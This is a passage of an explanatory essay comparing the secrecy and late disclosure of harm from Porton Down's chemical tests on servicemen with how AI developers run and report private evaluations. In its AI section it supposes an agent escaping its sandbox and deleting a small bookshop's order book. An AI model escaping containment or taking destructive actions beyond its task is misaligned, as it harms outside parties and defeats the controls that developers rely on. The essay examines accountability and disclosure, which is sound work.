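# Delayed disclosure of harm from secret tests at Porton Down, and how AI developers report harm from internal experiments

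## What was tested at Porton Down, and what AI developers test in private

Porton Down is a government research site near Salisbury, in southern England, where British scientists have studied chemical weapons and defences against them since 1916. Between 1939 and 1989, about 20,000 servicemen took part in tests there under the Service Volunteer Programme. One serviceman, Ronald Maddison, died in 1953 after a test with the nerve agent sarin. A public inquest (in England, a coroner's inquiry into how a person died) did not return a verdict of unlawful killing until 2004.

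AI companies also test in private. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, and Anthropic, the maker of Claude, run many of their tests on models they have not yet released, and some recent tests have harmed outsiders or users. Most of those harms are much less serious than a death by sarin. But as at Porton Down, outsiders cannot see the tests, so the people harmed depend on the organisation responsible to discover the harm and tell them.

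### Who ran the site, and how many men went there

The German army first used chemical weapons on 22 April 1915, the British retaliated with their own five months later, and the War Department acquired land at Porton in 1916. *War Office, Ministry of Supply, Ministry of Defence*, the National Archives' catalogue entry for the site's technical papers, gives this history and lists the site's later names and owners. The Ministry of Supply took the site over from the War Office in 1939, the War Department got it back in 1959, and the new Ministry of Defence inherited it in 1964. The scientists worked on both attack and defence until 1956, when Britain gave up its chemical weapons and the work became purely defensive.

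Estimates of the number of volunteers vary with the years covered. The Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl), which runs the site today, gives a total of over 20,000 since 1916 in *The Truth About Porton Down*. *Cohort Profile* (Archer, Keegan and colleagues, 2022), which describes the main health study of the veterans, counts 19,233 men and a few women between April 1941 and the end of 1989. An earlier paper from the same study, *Exposures recorded for participants in the UK Chemical Warfare Agent Human Research* (Keegan, Walker and colleagues, 2009), gives 18,276. The difference of 957 is exactly the number of people whom the researchers could not trace in the national registers or never submitted for tracing. The journalist Rob Evans, cited in the historian Talitha Bolton's *Putting Consent in Context* (2011), thinks the true total is nearer 30,000. In 2015 The Independent reported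 an estimate by the historian Ulf Schmidt of up to 30,000 experiments, rather than volunteers, on more than 14,000 soldiers between 1945 and 1989.

Most of the volunteers attended before 1965. Graham Pearson, then the site's chief executive, put the number from 1965 to 1994 at about 5,400, with only 413 in the last five years, in a letter to an MP printed in Parliament's official record, Hansard (*HC Deb 07 March 1995 vol 256 cc119-25W*, 1995). Subtracting his figure from the cohort study's total leaves roughly 14,000 men, about three in four, who attended before 1965. Visits were usually short. Keegan and colleagues found a median of two days of testing per man, with four days between the first test and the last. The veterans in the health study, about half of whom had been to Porton Down, had a median age of 18 when they joined up, and nearly all entered at the lowest rank.

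### From mustard gas to antidotes

The experiment books list 492 chemicals. According to Medical Xpress (2009), 58 per cent of the men had tests with blistering agents, 20 per cent with nerve agents and 67 per cent with other chemicals. Many men had more than one kind of test. Men often wore a respirator or protective clothing, so the dose that reached the body may have been very low.

During the Second World War, Porton Down mainly tested mustard gas, an oily liquid that blisters the skin, eyes and lungs hours after contact. Keegan and colleagues count 3,771 men (37 per cent of those exposed to sulphur mustard) who developed a blister or dead tissue. Some wartime tests were improvised. In one, according to an NZ Herald report on an ethics review that British ministers had commissioned, staff gave an unknown substance from captured German shells to men and rabbits at the same time, and stopped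 when a rabbit died.

In 1945 the Allies learned that Germany had developed a new class of weapon, nerve agents, and Porton Down tested these on servicemen until 1987. A nerve agent blocks cholinesterase, the enzyme that clears away the chemical signal between nerves and muscles. The signal then continues, the muscles seize, and a large enough dose stops the victim's breathing. Staff could track the effects of a small dose by measuring cholinesterase in the blood and watching the pupils shrink. Keegan and colleagues found that 1,033 (31 per cent) of the men tested with sarin lost at least 30 per cent of their cholinesterase activity.

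In the 1960s, Porton Down tested drugs meant to confuse an enemy without killing him. Bolton (2008), in *Consent and the Construction of the Volunteer*, describes archive film of soldiers sorting cards and matching patterns under the influence of an "incapacitating agent". Between 1964 and 1968, Porton Down gave LSD to whole units on exercise, in trials code-named Moneybags, Recount and Small Change. *Mortality and cancer incidence in UK military veterans involved in human experiments*, a later paper from the health study, counts nearly 5,000 tests with 44 chemicals from 1960 to 1964 alone. Porton Down also tested tear gases, and this work grew with the Troubles in Northern Ireland.

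Later work focused on protecting soldiers with tablets taken before a nerve agent attack, antidotes taken afterwards, and suits. According to Pearson, by the early 1990s the studies covered the side effects of medicines and tested protective equipment with harmless substitutes for the real agents. The phases overlapped, though. In 1983 a 19-year-old signaller, Ian Foulkes, walked in circles to the beat of a metronome for 30 minutes while sarin came through the vents. He told Forces News that his windpipe seemed to shrink to the width of a straw and that half an hour after he left the chamber "effectively I was blind". In his letters, Pearson describes the concentrations in such tests as "very low and medically safe".

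### Recruitment, pay and the Official Secrets Act

Porton Down recruited through armed forces channels, sent requests months ahead, and offered extra pay. Records of the older rates are poor, and Pearson said that finding them back to 1979 would cost too much. A volunteer earned £1.34 per test in 1990 and £1.70 in 1995. A study contained between 100 and 400 tests and lasted from three days to four weeks, so a man earned about £170 to £500 before tax. On arrival he had a medical examination, and an officer not involved in the study explained it in lay terms and told him that he could leave at any stage.

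That is the procedure of the 1990s, as Porton Down's chief executive described it. How far it was followed in earlier decades is disputed. Some veterans say recruiters told them they were helping to find a cure for the common cold. Schmidt believes that most of the men never had enough information to give proper consent, whereas Dstl maintains that the programme always met the highest ethical standards of its day. Bolton argues in her thesis that loose practice on consent was common in British medical research of the time, but that the men at Porton Down were also soldiers facing scientists, many of whom held military rank.

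No committee with external members advised on Porton Down's human studies until 1965. Up to 1953, Porton Down referred each proposed series of human tests to the War Office or, later, the Ministry of Supply. After Maddison's death, it also consulted service ministers. A safety committee followed in 1963, made up entirely of Porton Down staff.

Newsreel film of a protest in June 1963 shows signs on the perimeter reading "Official Secrets Act. Prohibited Place." The Act of 1911 made it a crime for anyone in Crown service to pass on official information without authority, with a penalty of up to two years in prison. Servicemen signed a paper about the Act, but it applied to them whether or not they signed. Parliament narrowed the offence in 1989 to certain kinds of information, including defence. In December 1994 a defence minister, Nicholas Soames, confirmed that the Acts still covered volunteers,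 as they did all other government employees, and added that a volunteer's own doctor could have the medical records on request (Hansard, *HC Deb 20 December 1994 vol 251 cc1186-7W*, 1994). A man who had seen Maddison's collapse told the Guardian that a medical officer made him sign something and threatened him with prison if he talked, according to IFLScience.

Secrecy of this kind affects what an organisation can learn about its own tests. Once a volunteer had returned to his unit, its medical officer was responsible for his health. Pearson told Parliament that no service doctor had ever asked Porton Down about a former volunteer's illness, and partly for this reason he believed that the men had come to no harm. But a doctor could only ask if he knew that his patient had been there, and the patient had reason to keep quiet. Pearson also had better evidence, as staff had compared some volunteers'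 medical records with those of a control group and found no difference. Still, six years later a defence minister conceded in Hansard's *HC Deb 01 May 2001 vol 367 cc550-1W* (2001) that the ministry had never made a full search of the Porton Down archives.

### What AI developers test

An evaluation is a test that measures what an AI model can do or how it behaves. The simplest kind is an exam, in which the tester asks the model a few hundred questions and counts the right answers. An exam can hardly hurt anybody, but testing agents is riskier. An agent is an AI model that carries out a task by itself over many steps, using software tools. It runs a command, reads the result, chooses the next command, and may go on like this for hours. To find out whether an agent can break into a computer network, testers have to give it a network and let it try.

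AI developers run these tests in a sandbox, a closed computing environment meant to keep the model under test away from outside systems. It is usually one or more simulated computers with copies of real software and invented data, and with the internet connection cut or limited to a short list of addresses. Cutting the connection completely is safer but makes the test less realistic, because ordinary computer work involves looking things up and downloading software. Testers therefore sometimes leave some internet access. To the model, a real website and a mock one can look much the same.

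Models on sale come with safeguards, which include training to refuse dangerous requests and filters that block dangerous answers. Developers switch these off for some evaluations, because a model that refuses to write an attack program scores zero whether or not it could have written one. Users do find ways round safeguards, and a thief who copied the model could remove them, so the developer wants to know what the model can do without them. Porton Down had a comparable reason for exposing men without protective clothing. A model without safeguards is more dangerous than the version on sale, so the sandbox has to contain it.

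Many of these tests involve an internal-only model, which a developer uses or tests but has not released. Employees may work with such a model for months, often giving it access to the company's systems. If the model does something harmful, there are no customers to report it.

Developers also hand some evaluations to outside firms, because a cybersecurity company knows how real intruders work, few AI engineers know much virology, and a developer that evaluates its own model has a motive to be lenient. But outsourcing puts a second organisation between an accident and the people responsible for the model. The outside firm may hold the logs, which record each step an agent took, and nobody learns of a mishap until someone at one of the two companies reads them.

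Some tests involve members of the public. Before a full release, a developer may give a new version of a chatbot to a small share of its users and compare their ratings and habits with everyone else's, usually without telling them which version they have. The volunteers at Porton Down at least knew they were in an experiment, though they may not have understood what it involved. Chatbot users in such a trial may not know even that, and the owner of a website that an agent attacks by mistake has not agreed to take part.

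### Reasons for keeping quiet

Porton Down justified its secrecy on grounds of national security. A hostile government would have wanted to know how much sarin disables a soldier, or how well British protection worked. This is a strong argument for keeping doses and equipment secret, but a much weaker one for hiding that a particular man had been in a particular test, which his doctor needed to know and an enemy could barely use. Bolton notes that reports of the research went to allied governments under an agreement with the United States and Canada, so the secrecy was not total.

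AI developers have several reasons for withholding details of an accident, and some last longer than others. If an agent gets in through an unknown flaw in someone's software, publishing the details helps criminals until the flaw is fixed. Competition lasts longer, since an account of an accident can reveal what an unreleased model can do and how the company trains it. Another reason is legal privilege, the rule that keeps communications between a client and a lawyer out of court. A company that expects a lawsuit may run its investigation through its lawyers and publish little of it, for fear of losing that protection. But privilege covers what the company told its lawyers, not the underlying facts, so it gives no reason to hide from a victim that something happened.

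### Measuring the delay

Detection delay is the time from a harm to when the organisation running the test learns of it. Notice delay is the time from when the organisation learns of the harm to when those harmed are told. Publication delay starts at the same point and ends with the first public account. A report is complete to the extent that it covers everyone harmed, what happened to them and why.

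Suppose a company tests an agent on 1 March, and the agent escapes its sandbox and deletes the order book of a small online bookshop. An engineer reads the logs on 20 March. The company writes to the bookseller on 3 April and publishes a post about the accident on 19 May. The detection delay is 19 days. Counted from detection, the notice delay is 14 days and the publication delay is 60. In July someone rereads the logs and finds two more affected shops. The May post was prompt enough, but it covered only one of the three victims, and the detection delay for the other two was at least four months.

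Notice delay and publication delay both start from the day the organisation knows about the harm, so an organisation that never checks its logs can score well on both. Detection delay catches this, provided that someone eventually looks. It is easy to measure for a deleted order book or for Maddison, whose death the staff knew about the same day. Staff may never have learned that a man fell ill ten years after leaving Porton Down, in which case there is no detection date to use.

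## The death of Ronald Maddison and the secret inquest of 1953

On 6 May 1953 technicians at Porton Down put sarin on the arm of Ronald Maddison, a 20-year-old leading aircraftman in the Royal Air Force. He felt ill about 20 minutes later and was dead by about 11 that morning, so the staff knew of the harm at once. His father attended an inquest that ended ten days after the death, and a minister told Parliament about the death on 9 June. These disclosures were fairly prompt, but the father was not allowed to repeat what he had heard, the minister did not mention sarin, and more than 50 years passed before a jury heard the evidence in public.

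### Sarin on uniform cloth

Porton Down began testing sarin on men in October 1951. In most of its sarin tests men breathed the vapour, but in this series staff dripped the liquid onto a man's forearm, on bare skin or on pieces of uniform cloth. Accounts of the aim differ. Lashmar (1999), in *Police investigate Porton Down trial*, reported from the site's documents that the scientists wanted to know how much agent it took to get through a uniform. Milmo (2004), in *RAF Servicemen Unlawfully Killed By British Government*, quoted a harsher purpose for the tests on Maddison and 348 others, which was to "discover the dosage of GB sarin which would cause incapacity or death". (GB is the military code for sarin.) Both can be true, since an army that wants to know how much agent gets through a uniform would also want to know how it affects the wearer.

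The scientists were looking for the LD50, the dose that kills half of the people who receive it, according to The Independent's *Inquest opens into 1953 Porton Down death* (2004). IFLScience's *Death Secrets and Steel Coffins* explains that they planned to give doses the men would survive and extrapolate from the effects. They measured the fall in each man's cholinesterase, the enzyme that nerve agents block, and extended the trend to estimate what a larger dose would do. Such estimates get more reliable as the real doses get closer to the lethal one, so the method gave the scientists a reason to raise the dose.

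According to Ulf Schmidt's article *Cold War at Porton Down* (2006), staff recorded the first adverse reaction in February 1953, 16 months into the sarin tests. On 27 April they gave six men 300 milligrams of sarin each, and one of them, John Patrick Kelly, fell into a coma but recovered. Porton Down cut the dose to 200 milligrams, continued the series, and tested Maddison nine days later.

In its official history, quoted in The Independent's *Eyewitness offers crucial evidence on nerve gas death*, Porton Down defended the dose, which had been cut by one third, as one "already applied to 70 other volunteers without lasting ill effects". This is weaker evidence of safety than it sounds, because if a dose kills one man in 50, there is still about a one in four chance that 70 men in a row will survive it. The staff had also just seen a man lose consciousness at one and a half times the dose,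 which is a narrow margin for a poison whose effect varies from person to person.

Alastair Hay, a toxicologist at Leeds University, read the scientists' briefing notes in 1999 and concluded that they knew the doses could kill. "They were playing with fire," he told The Independent, and he thought they had come close to killing several others. Hay was inferring what the scientists knew from papers more than 40 years old, and they could have known that a dose might kill without expecting it to. Still, after Kelly's coma, it is hard to believe that the risk surprised anyone running the series.

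### The morning of 6 May

Maddison came from Consett in County Durham and worked as a mechanic at RAF Ballykelly in Northern Ireland. Porton Down offered him 15 shillings and a three-day pass for taking part, and he planned to put the money towards an engagement ring for his girlfriend, Mary Pyle. He arrived at Porton Down on 2 May.

At ten o'clock on the 6th, Maddison went into the chamber with five other men. They wore respirators, woollen hats and oversize overalls, but no proper protective clothing. Lashmar notes that a single milligram of sarin can kill if inhaled. The respirators protected the men's lungs, but only cloth covered the skin where the sarin was applied. Staff checked the respirators with tear gas, then applied sarin to each man in turn. Maddison was fourth. At 10:17 a technician put 20 drops of 10 milligrams each on two layers of uniform cloth on the inside of his left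 forearm. The men had pencils and paper to play noughts and crosses while they waited.

After about 20 minutes Maddison began to sweat and said he felt "pretty queer". Staff took the cloth off, and he walked, perhaps with help, about 30 metres to a bench. There he complained that he was going deaf, collapsed and started gasping for breath. The scientists injected him with atropine, a drug that counters nerve agents, and an ambulance got him to the site's medical unit at 10:47. He died at about 11, about 43 minutes after the first drops, although nobody formally pronounced him dead until half past one.

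Alfred Thornhill, an ambulance driver, saw Maddison convulsing on the floor, with matter coming out of his mouth that looked "like frogspawn or tapioca". He said the staff "were all panicking". Thornhill was recalling events from 50 years earlier, so his account deserves some caution, but the convulsions fit the other accounts of that morning. The Taipei Times (2003) reported that Thornhill, by then 70 and retired, had never spoken about it in public before because he feared the Ministry of Defence would send him to prison.

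### The inquest behind closed doors

A pathologist examined the body at Salisbury Infirmary and gave the cause of death as asphyxia. The Wiltshire coroner, Harold Dale, held the inquest on 8 and 16 May and closed it to the public on grounds of national security. His verdict was misadventure, which covers a lawful act that goes wrong by accident. The modern term is "accident" (Chemistry World, 2004).

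Asphyxia was an accurate but incomplete description of how Maddison died. A man whose breathing a nerve agent has stopped dies from lack of oxygen, but people also die of asphyxia when they choke on food. Because the word left out what had stopped Maddison's breathing, it was convenient later, when officials had to explain his death to people who were not allowed to hear about sarin.

Dale allowed Maddison's father, John, to attend. The authorities warned John that they would prosecute him under the Official Secrets Act if he told anyone, even his family, how his son had died. The threat was credible because the 1911 Act also covered people outside government to whom an official had confided information.

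In 2002 the High Court quashed Dale's verdict, and the summary of its ruling, *In re Maddison (Deceased)*, gives as one of the reasons that "material facts had not been made known to the coroner". The Independent linked the ruling to confirmation that Maddison and the five men with him had received 200 milligrams of "pure" sarin. Closed hearings are usually defended as a way to let the court see everything, including what the public may not, but Dale reached his verdict in a closed inquest without facts that the High Court thought important.

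### Whether Dale could have sat in public

The law allowed Dale to hold the inquest in private but did not require him to. In 1950 the Home Secretary, James Chuter Ede, told an MP that inquests were ordinarily open, but that a High Court ruling of 1827 allowed a coroner to sit in private "for reasons which appear to him necessary and proper". In the same exchange, recorded in Hansard (1950), he said that coroners were independent judicial officers who answered to no government department. The decision to exclude the public from Maddison's inquest was therefore formally Dale's own, whatever advice he had.

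The High Court read the 1827 ruling narrowly in *Secretary of State for the Home Department, R (on the application of)* (2010), a case about the inquests into the London bombings of 2005. Lord Justice Maurice Kay took it to decide only that a coroner could have a disruptive busybody removed from the room. On that reading, the ruling did not give coroners a general power to hold a whole inquest in secret.

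The Coroners Rules 1953, made in the year that Maddison died, replaced this loose discretion with a written test. Rule 14 required every inquest to be public unless the coroner considered that national security required excluding the public. As the High Court pointed out in 2010, the later rule of 1984 had the same form, which let a coroner close all or part of an inquest. Dale's secrecy rested on a generous reading of one old case under the older law and on his own view of national security under Rule 14, but he could have sat in public under either.

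The coroner in 1953 could also have heard most of the case in public and the rest in private. David Masters, the coroner at the second inquest in 2004, did this, closing the court only for five documents that the Pentagon had released reluctantly. The argument for secrecy was stronger in 1953, when the tests were recent and Britain, the United States and Canada were still developing these weapons. It justified hiding the dose tables and perhaps the name of the agent, but hardly the fact that scientists had put a nerve agent on a man's arm and he had died of it.

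Closed inquests were also rare, at least in later years. In 1970 a Home Office minister, Elystan Morgan, told Parliament that he was not aware of any coroner using the national security exception in recent years (Hansard, 1970). Dale's treatment of the relatives matched what became the accepted reading of the rule, since the High Court held in 2010 that a coroner could exclude the public but not the family. The rule gave nobody the power to silence the family afterwards, so the authorities used the Official Secrets Act.

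### "Personal idiosyncrasy"

Porton Down held its own court of inquiry, which put the death down to "personal idiosyncrasy". The court found that Maddison either was unusually sensitive to sarin or had absorbed it through his skin faster than other men did.

This may well be true. All six men in the chamber were to have the same experiment, and 70 earlier volunteers had received the same dose, but only Maddison died. It is reasonable to think that something about his body, or the way the liquid soaked through on his arm, set him apart.

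Maddison's unusual sensitivity is a poor explanation of the accident, though, because the scientists' own method depended on people differing in sensitivity. The LD50 is the dose that kills half the people exposed to it. Anyone estimating it knows that some men will be much more sensitive than average, and has to set the dose for the most sensitive man in the room, whom nobody can identify in advance. Kelly had also reacted severely on 27 April, nine days earlier, at a higher dose. After two such cases in under a fortnight, it was hard to keep treating a severe reaction as a freak event. By blaming Maddison's sensitivity, the court avoided the more awkward question of why the tests had continued after Kelly's reaction.

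### The body and the family

The authorities sent Maddison's body home in a steel coffin with the lid bolted down. They had kept samples of his brain, spinal cord, skin, muscle, stomach, lung and gut, and scientists used these in toxicology experiments over several years. The family had not given permission and did not know.

John Maddison received £40 for the funeral, made up of £20 for black clothes, £16 for the undertaker and £4 for catering. According to Milmo, government lawyers also recommended offering the relatives a pension to "dispose of the case", and remarked, "Least said, soonest mended". Schmidt attributes the proverb to the secretary of the Coroners' Society, the coroners' professional body. The difference matters a little because the secretary spoke for officials whose job was to find out how people die, not to protect a client.

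The family seems to have had no way to challenge any of this. The father had heard the evidence but risked prosecution if he discussed it, even if he only asked a solicitor whether the verdict was sound. The others could complain, but they knew of few grounds for doing so except that they could not open the coffin. Maddison's sister, Lillias Craik, was 70 when the second inquest began. "My family has never been told why he had to die so young," she said.

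### What changed at Porton Down

The Minister of Supply, Duncan Sandys, whose department ran the site, suspended "further trials of this kind" and said that they would not resume until a technical study of the accident was complete. But the second inquest heard that staff carried out more sarin tests on people in 1953 after the government had ordered a halt, so either the suspension was narrower than it sounds or Porton Down did not keep to it. If "trials of this kind" meant only liquid sarin on the skin, tests with vapour could have continued without breaching the suspension, though anyone who read the statement at the time would probably have understood it more broadly.

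The fullest official summary of the longer-term changes came 41 years later, in a letter from Graham Pearson in Hansard (1994). He wrote that "eminent independent scientists" had held a detailed inquiry into the death and that new guidelines for the safety of volunteers had followed. That inquiry was presumably separate from Porton Down's internal court of inquiry. Pearson gave no dose limits, but he wrote that no volunteer had died in the 40 years since Maddison's death.

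Porton Down went on testing nerve agents on men until 1987 without another death, which is decent evidence that the doses did come down. The absence of deaths is not evidence about slower illnesses, which might appear years after a man had left. Changes in who reviewed the trials came much more slowly. Porton Down now consulted service ministers, who could judge whether a test was worth the political risk better than they could judge a dose of sarin. It took 12 years for a committee with outside members to begin advising on the human studies.

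### What ministers told Parliament

The first public account came 34 days after the death. John Morrison, the MP for Salisbury, asked for a statement on the recent fatal accident at the site, and Hansard (1953) prints Sandys's written reply of 9 June. Sandys gave Maddison's name, rank and date of death, and attributed the death to asphyxia following "a trial with war gas". He mentioned the coroner's inquest but not its verdict or that it had been secret. He also said that staff had taken "all the same precautions" as in many thousands of previous trials. This was meant to reassure, but it did not show that the precautions were adequate, since Kelly had fallen into a coma despite similar precautions.

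Two weeks later another MP, Tom Driberg, asked how many trials since 1945 had ended in fatal accidents, and how many men had been "disabled for considerable periods of time". Sandys replied in Hansard on 22 June that there had been no accidents of either kind apart from the case on 6 May. Nine days before that case, Kelly had fallen into a coma in the same series of tests. He recovered, so Sandys's answer was literally correct if the coma was short, and Sandys may not even have known about him. But Driberg was plainly trying to find out whether Maddison's death was a one-off, and a reader of the answer would have concluded that nothing else had gone badly wrong.

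By the autumn, Parliament was openly discussing nerve gas. On 9 November Ian Winterbottom asked Sandys whether anyone had found an antidote to nerve gases, and how the government would recognise the service of "Ronald Madison", as Hansard spells the name, who had died in the search for one. Sandys did not dispute that it had been a nerve gas test. He called it "one of many thousands of similar tests" over a considerable number of years. This cannot be right if "similar" means tests with nerve agents. Porton Down's records contain 4,299 nerve agent tests between 1945 and 1987, and the sarin tests had begun only 19 months before Maddison died. The total could reach "many thousands" only if it included tests with mustard gas and the other chemicals that the site had used since the First World War, none of which works as sarin does.

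Winterbottom tried again eight days later, asking whether the forces should accept National Servicemen, the young men doing compulsory military service, as volunteers when many were under age. Nigel Birch, a junior defence minister, answered that staff "clearly explained" the experiment to the men and then gave them a chance to withdraw. He added, according to Hansard, that there had been only one fatal accident since 1922. Many veterans later disputed that the experiments had been clearly explained. Birch's statement about deaths held up, and Dstl still describes Maddison as the only member of the forces to have died as a direct result of the tests.

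Dstl also maintains that Porton Down "has always been open about the fact" that Maddison died at the site. Taken literally, the claim is fair, because anyone with access to Hansard could have learned in June 1953 that a named airman had died there after a trial with war gas. But they could not have learned how much sarin he had received, that another man had nearly died nine days before, or that the coroner had sat in secret. Those facts might have led someone to ask for a second inquest.

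In 1994 Llew Smith, an MP, asked how many servicemen had died in experiments with chemical or biological agents. Pearson referred him to Sandys's answers of June 1953 and wrote that Maddison had died "from the effects of asphyxia after taking part in a trial". He repeated Sandys's sentence almost word for word but left out the phrase "with war gas".

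## Volunteers who could not obtain their records: the case of Thomas Roche

Nobody disputed that Ronald Maddison had died at Porton Down, but the men who survived the tests had more to prove. A man who fell ill 20 years later and blamed the tests had to show what staff had given him and how much, and ideally that other men given the same thing had also fallen ill. Porton Down held whatever records existed of the doses, and nobody had tracked the illnesses.

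Thomas Roche joined the British army at 15, served in the Royal Engineers and breathed a nerve agent at Porton Down in July 1963. He started looking for his records in 1987 and saw the first of them in December 1997. He took his complaint to the European Court of Human Rights, where 17 judges described his search in detail in *Case of Roche v. the United Kingdom* (2005).

### Two tests in July 1963

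Porton Down's books show that Roche stayed from 13 to 19 July 1963 and took part in two tests. One used GF, or cyclosarin, a nerve agent closely related to sarin. According to the government, he took a single breath of diluted vapour through a tube, held it for two seconds and breathed out. Roche remembered a sealed cubicle, a mask over his mouth and nose, a voice from a loudspeaker, and a tightness in his chest that later wore off. He said staff had told him beforehand that the test "could not harm a mouse".

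The other test measured how well protective clothing kept out mustard gas. Staff put a weak solution on each man's upper arm and excluded him from the test if he had a small red mark there a day later. The remaining men wore samples of protective cloth against the body. Staff put a drop of the solution on the cloth and checked the skin underneath after six and 24 hours.

Roche said he had also been at Porton Down in the spring of 1962, when staff strapped him to a chair in an unventilated room and taped patches carrying mustard gas to his skin. No record of this visit survives. Porton Down's secretary, who spoke to Roche in November 1989, wrote in a file note that he had some confidence that Roche had been a volunteer in both years. In a 1997 internal memorandum, staff conceded that a clerk might have left out Roche's name or written it down wrongly. A pensions tribunal accepted in 2004 that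 the 1962 visit had taken place.

Doctors found in 1981 that Roche had high blood pressure and asthma. By 1987 he was much worse, and he stopped work in about 1992.

### No check on the men after they left

In March 1994 Graham Pearson, the site's chief executive, wrote in a letter printed in Hansard (1994) that volunteers had a second medical examination before leaving, and that staff noted the visit on each volunteer's medical records. Roche's service medical records did not mention Porton Down, so staff either adopted this routine later or did not always follow it.

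After a man returned to his unit, it was a matter of chance whether Porton Down ever examined him again. Staff recalled a few men, but the examples Pearson gave in Hansard a year later, six men from one study and seven from another, came back so that staff could check whether a measurement was repeatable. Other men volunteered again, and Pearson took their good health on these "spontaneous and sporadic" occasions as a sign that nobody had been harmed. This sample is biased, because a man who had felt ill after his first visit was less likely to volunteer again.

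Staff also surveyed volunteers' health on paper, in reports of 1972, 1973 and 1989. Kemp and Moylan-Jones (1973), in *A Long-Term "Follow-Up" of Volunteers Exposed to GB (Sarin)*, compared the service medical records of 37 men exposed to sarin in 1952 and 1953 with those of 37 volunteers from other tests. They counted admissions to hospital or sick quarters, specialist appointments and days off sick, and found no significant difference between the groups. Moylan-Jones collected the data without knowing which group each man was in.

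The survey was careful, but it could only have caught effects that appeared quickly. Service records stop when a man leaves the forces, and the exposed men served for less than four more years on average. Roche's first diagnosis came 18 years after his tests. The groups were also too small to show much. Days off sick among the exposed men rose more than fivefold after the test, from 0.04 to 0.20 per week of service, while in the other group they rose only from 0.09 to 0.11. The researchers calculated a 15 to 20 per cent probability that the exposed men's rise arose by chance. That is too high to count as evidence of harm, and one long illness could have caused the rise (an exposed man left the forces with tuberculosis in a joint). But because the survey could miss an effect that large, its lack of findings is not very reassuring.

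Porton Down marked the report "Restricted". The minister Lewis Moonie arranged for a copy to go to the House of Commons Library in January 2001, more than 27 years later, according to Hansard (2001). He also said that nobody had followed up the 141 volunteers who took part in 1960s research on an incapacitating drug related to morphine.

Porton Down also considered a study of all the volunteers. The staff who looked into it judged it impractical, because records from before the late 1970s generally gave only a name, a service number and an age. They thought a study of later volunteers possible, but warned that it "may only serve to draw attention" to the site's interest in whether the men had long-term health problems. That concern was unrelated to whether a study would work. Despite the poor records, the later health study followed up nearly all the men.

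### What ministers told Parliament

Ministers pressed by MPs in 1994 and 1995 always answered that there was no evidence of harm. In February 1995 the Labour MP Rachel Squire asked whether Porton Down would study the long-term effects of its tests. Roger Freeman, a defence minister, replied in Hansard (1995) that there had been no evidence over the past 40 years that any volunteer had suffered harm, and that "therefore" he had no plans for a study. In May his colleague Nicholas Soames gave the same reason in Hansard for refusing an independent medical assessment of some 6,900 volunteers.

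This reasoning is close to circular. Evidence of slow-developing illnesses was unlikely to turn up without a study, and ministers then cited the lack of evidence as their reason not to have one. They did have Porton Down's own surveys, but those ended when the men left the forces.

The assurance also went back only 40 years from 1995, to 1955, so it left out the wartime mustard gas burns, John Patrick Kelly's coma and Maddison's death. Squire had asked about men tested during the war as well as later, including her constituent Harry Hogg. She said Porton Down was trying to deny that he had ever been there.

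In April 1995 Freeman worded the claim more carefully, saying in Hansard that no injury or illness over 40 years had "been shown" to result from the studies. But the men could hardly show such a link without their records. Squire also asked why volunteers could not use the Ministry of Defence's medical facilities to investigate their illnesses. Soames answered in Hansard (1995) that the National Health Service was responsible for people who had left the forces. Health service doctors knew far less about the tests than the ministry did.

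Officials also maintained that staff had always explained the tests to the men. In January 1996 they made one exception, for trials of mind-altering drugs such as LSD, where a full explanation might have spoiled the results (Hansard, 1996). Chris Mullin, a Labour MP, challenged this account in a Commons debate in March 1998 (Hansard, 1998). His constituent Gordon Bell had volunteered in about 1960, believing the research was into the common cold. Others remembered being told the same in the 1950s, and a man stationed at RAF Wattisham from 1971 to 1976 recalled that the station's orders carried several such requests for volunteers a year.

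John Reid, the armed forces minister, replied that Porton Down had never worked on the common cold and that the services, not the site, had recruited the men. Both accounts could be true if recruiters in the units used the story and nobody at Porton Down corrected it. Mullin thought the staff must have known.

Reid had also written to Mullin that there was no evidence of harm to former volunteers. Mullin called these "weasel words" and said, "No one has ever checked to find out." Reid conceded that there had been no systematic follow-up, but said that following up tens of thousands of men was almost impossible. He added that, after so much publicity, the ministry might have expected a flood of claims if the tests had done damage. The lack of claims is weak evidence, because a man could only complain if he connected an illness in his fifties with a few days in his youth, and some, like the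 ambulance driver Alfred Thornhill, still feared prison if they talked.

### From a hunger strike to a helpline

Roche had started with his own doctor. In late 1987 the ministry sent the doctor his service medical records "in confidence", so the doctor decided how much to tell him. The records contained nothing about Porton Down. In November 1989 Roche went on hunger strike outside the site, and on the fourth day Porton Down wrote to his doctor. Staff confirmed the GF test but enclosed no records, did not mention mustard gas by name and got some of the blood test results wrong. The doctor apparently told Roche only that everything was normal. Roche did not see the letter until 1994.

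When Roche asked the ministry directly that year, Porton Down replied that it was "entirely up to your own doctor" how much to pass on. A 1990 Act had given patients a right to see their health records, but only those made after November 1991 in connection with their care, so it did not cover the results he wanted from a 1963 experiment.

By then Roche was organising other veterans. In January 1994 he founded the Porton Down Volunteers Association, which grew to more than 300 members. He held a press conference in the House of Commons, appeared at another in April 1995 with Labour's defence spokesman, and asked MPs to put questions to ministers. Reid later said that publicity had prompted some former volunteers to get in touch.

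MPs obtained some records for individual veterans. In October 1996 the Conservative MP David Atkinson secured a Commons debate for another veteran, Michael Paynter. The next month Porton Down sent Bell details of one of the three visits he remembered. Staff had tested rubber patches on his skin and exposed him to CS gas and to pyrexal, a salmonella-derived substance that they hoped might disable an enemy. Porton Down could find no record of the other two visits.

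Labour won the election of May 1997, and Reid decided that the system for answering such requests was not working. He thought the secrecy encouraged belief in a conspiracy. He met volunteers in September, and on 2 December he sent Roche the attendance book entry for his stay, a summary of his two tests and a technical report on GF. These were the first original records Roche had seen, 34 years after the tests.

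The volunteers' helpline opened in February 1998. John Chisholm, who ran the defence research agency then in charge of Porton Down, said in Hansard (1998) that about 150 former volunteers had asked about their tests in the previous few years. Staff would now look up a caller's records, and he could visit the site to see them and talk to the scientists. About 170 people had used the service by mid-March, and by November 2001 staff had received requests about 750 individuals, according to Hansard (2001). Even for tests after 1970, Chisholm wrote in Hansard (2000), the only surviving record of a visit was often a single entry in a summary book, unless the man had been exposed to a chemical weapon.

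### Section 10 and the bar on claims for damages

Roche also wanted to sue. Until 1947 nobody could sue the British state itself for negligence or assault, on the principle that the king could do no wrong. The Crown Proceedings Act 1947 let most people sue, but section 10 kept the state's immunity for injuries to members of the armed forces. The immunity covered harm that another serviceman caused on duty, and harm from military premises, equipment or supplies. It applied only if a minister certified that the injury counted as attributable to service for the purposes of a war pension. In return, the injured man could claim a pension without proving that anyone was at fault.

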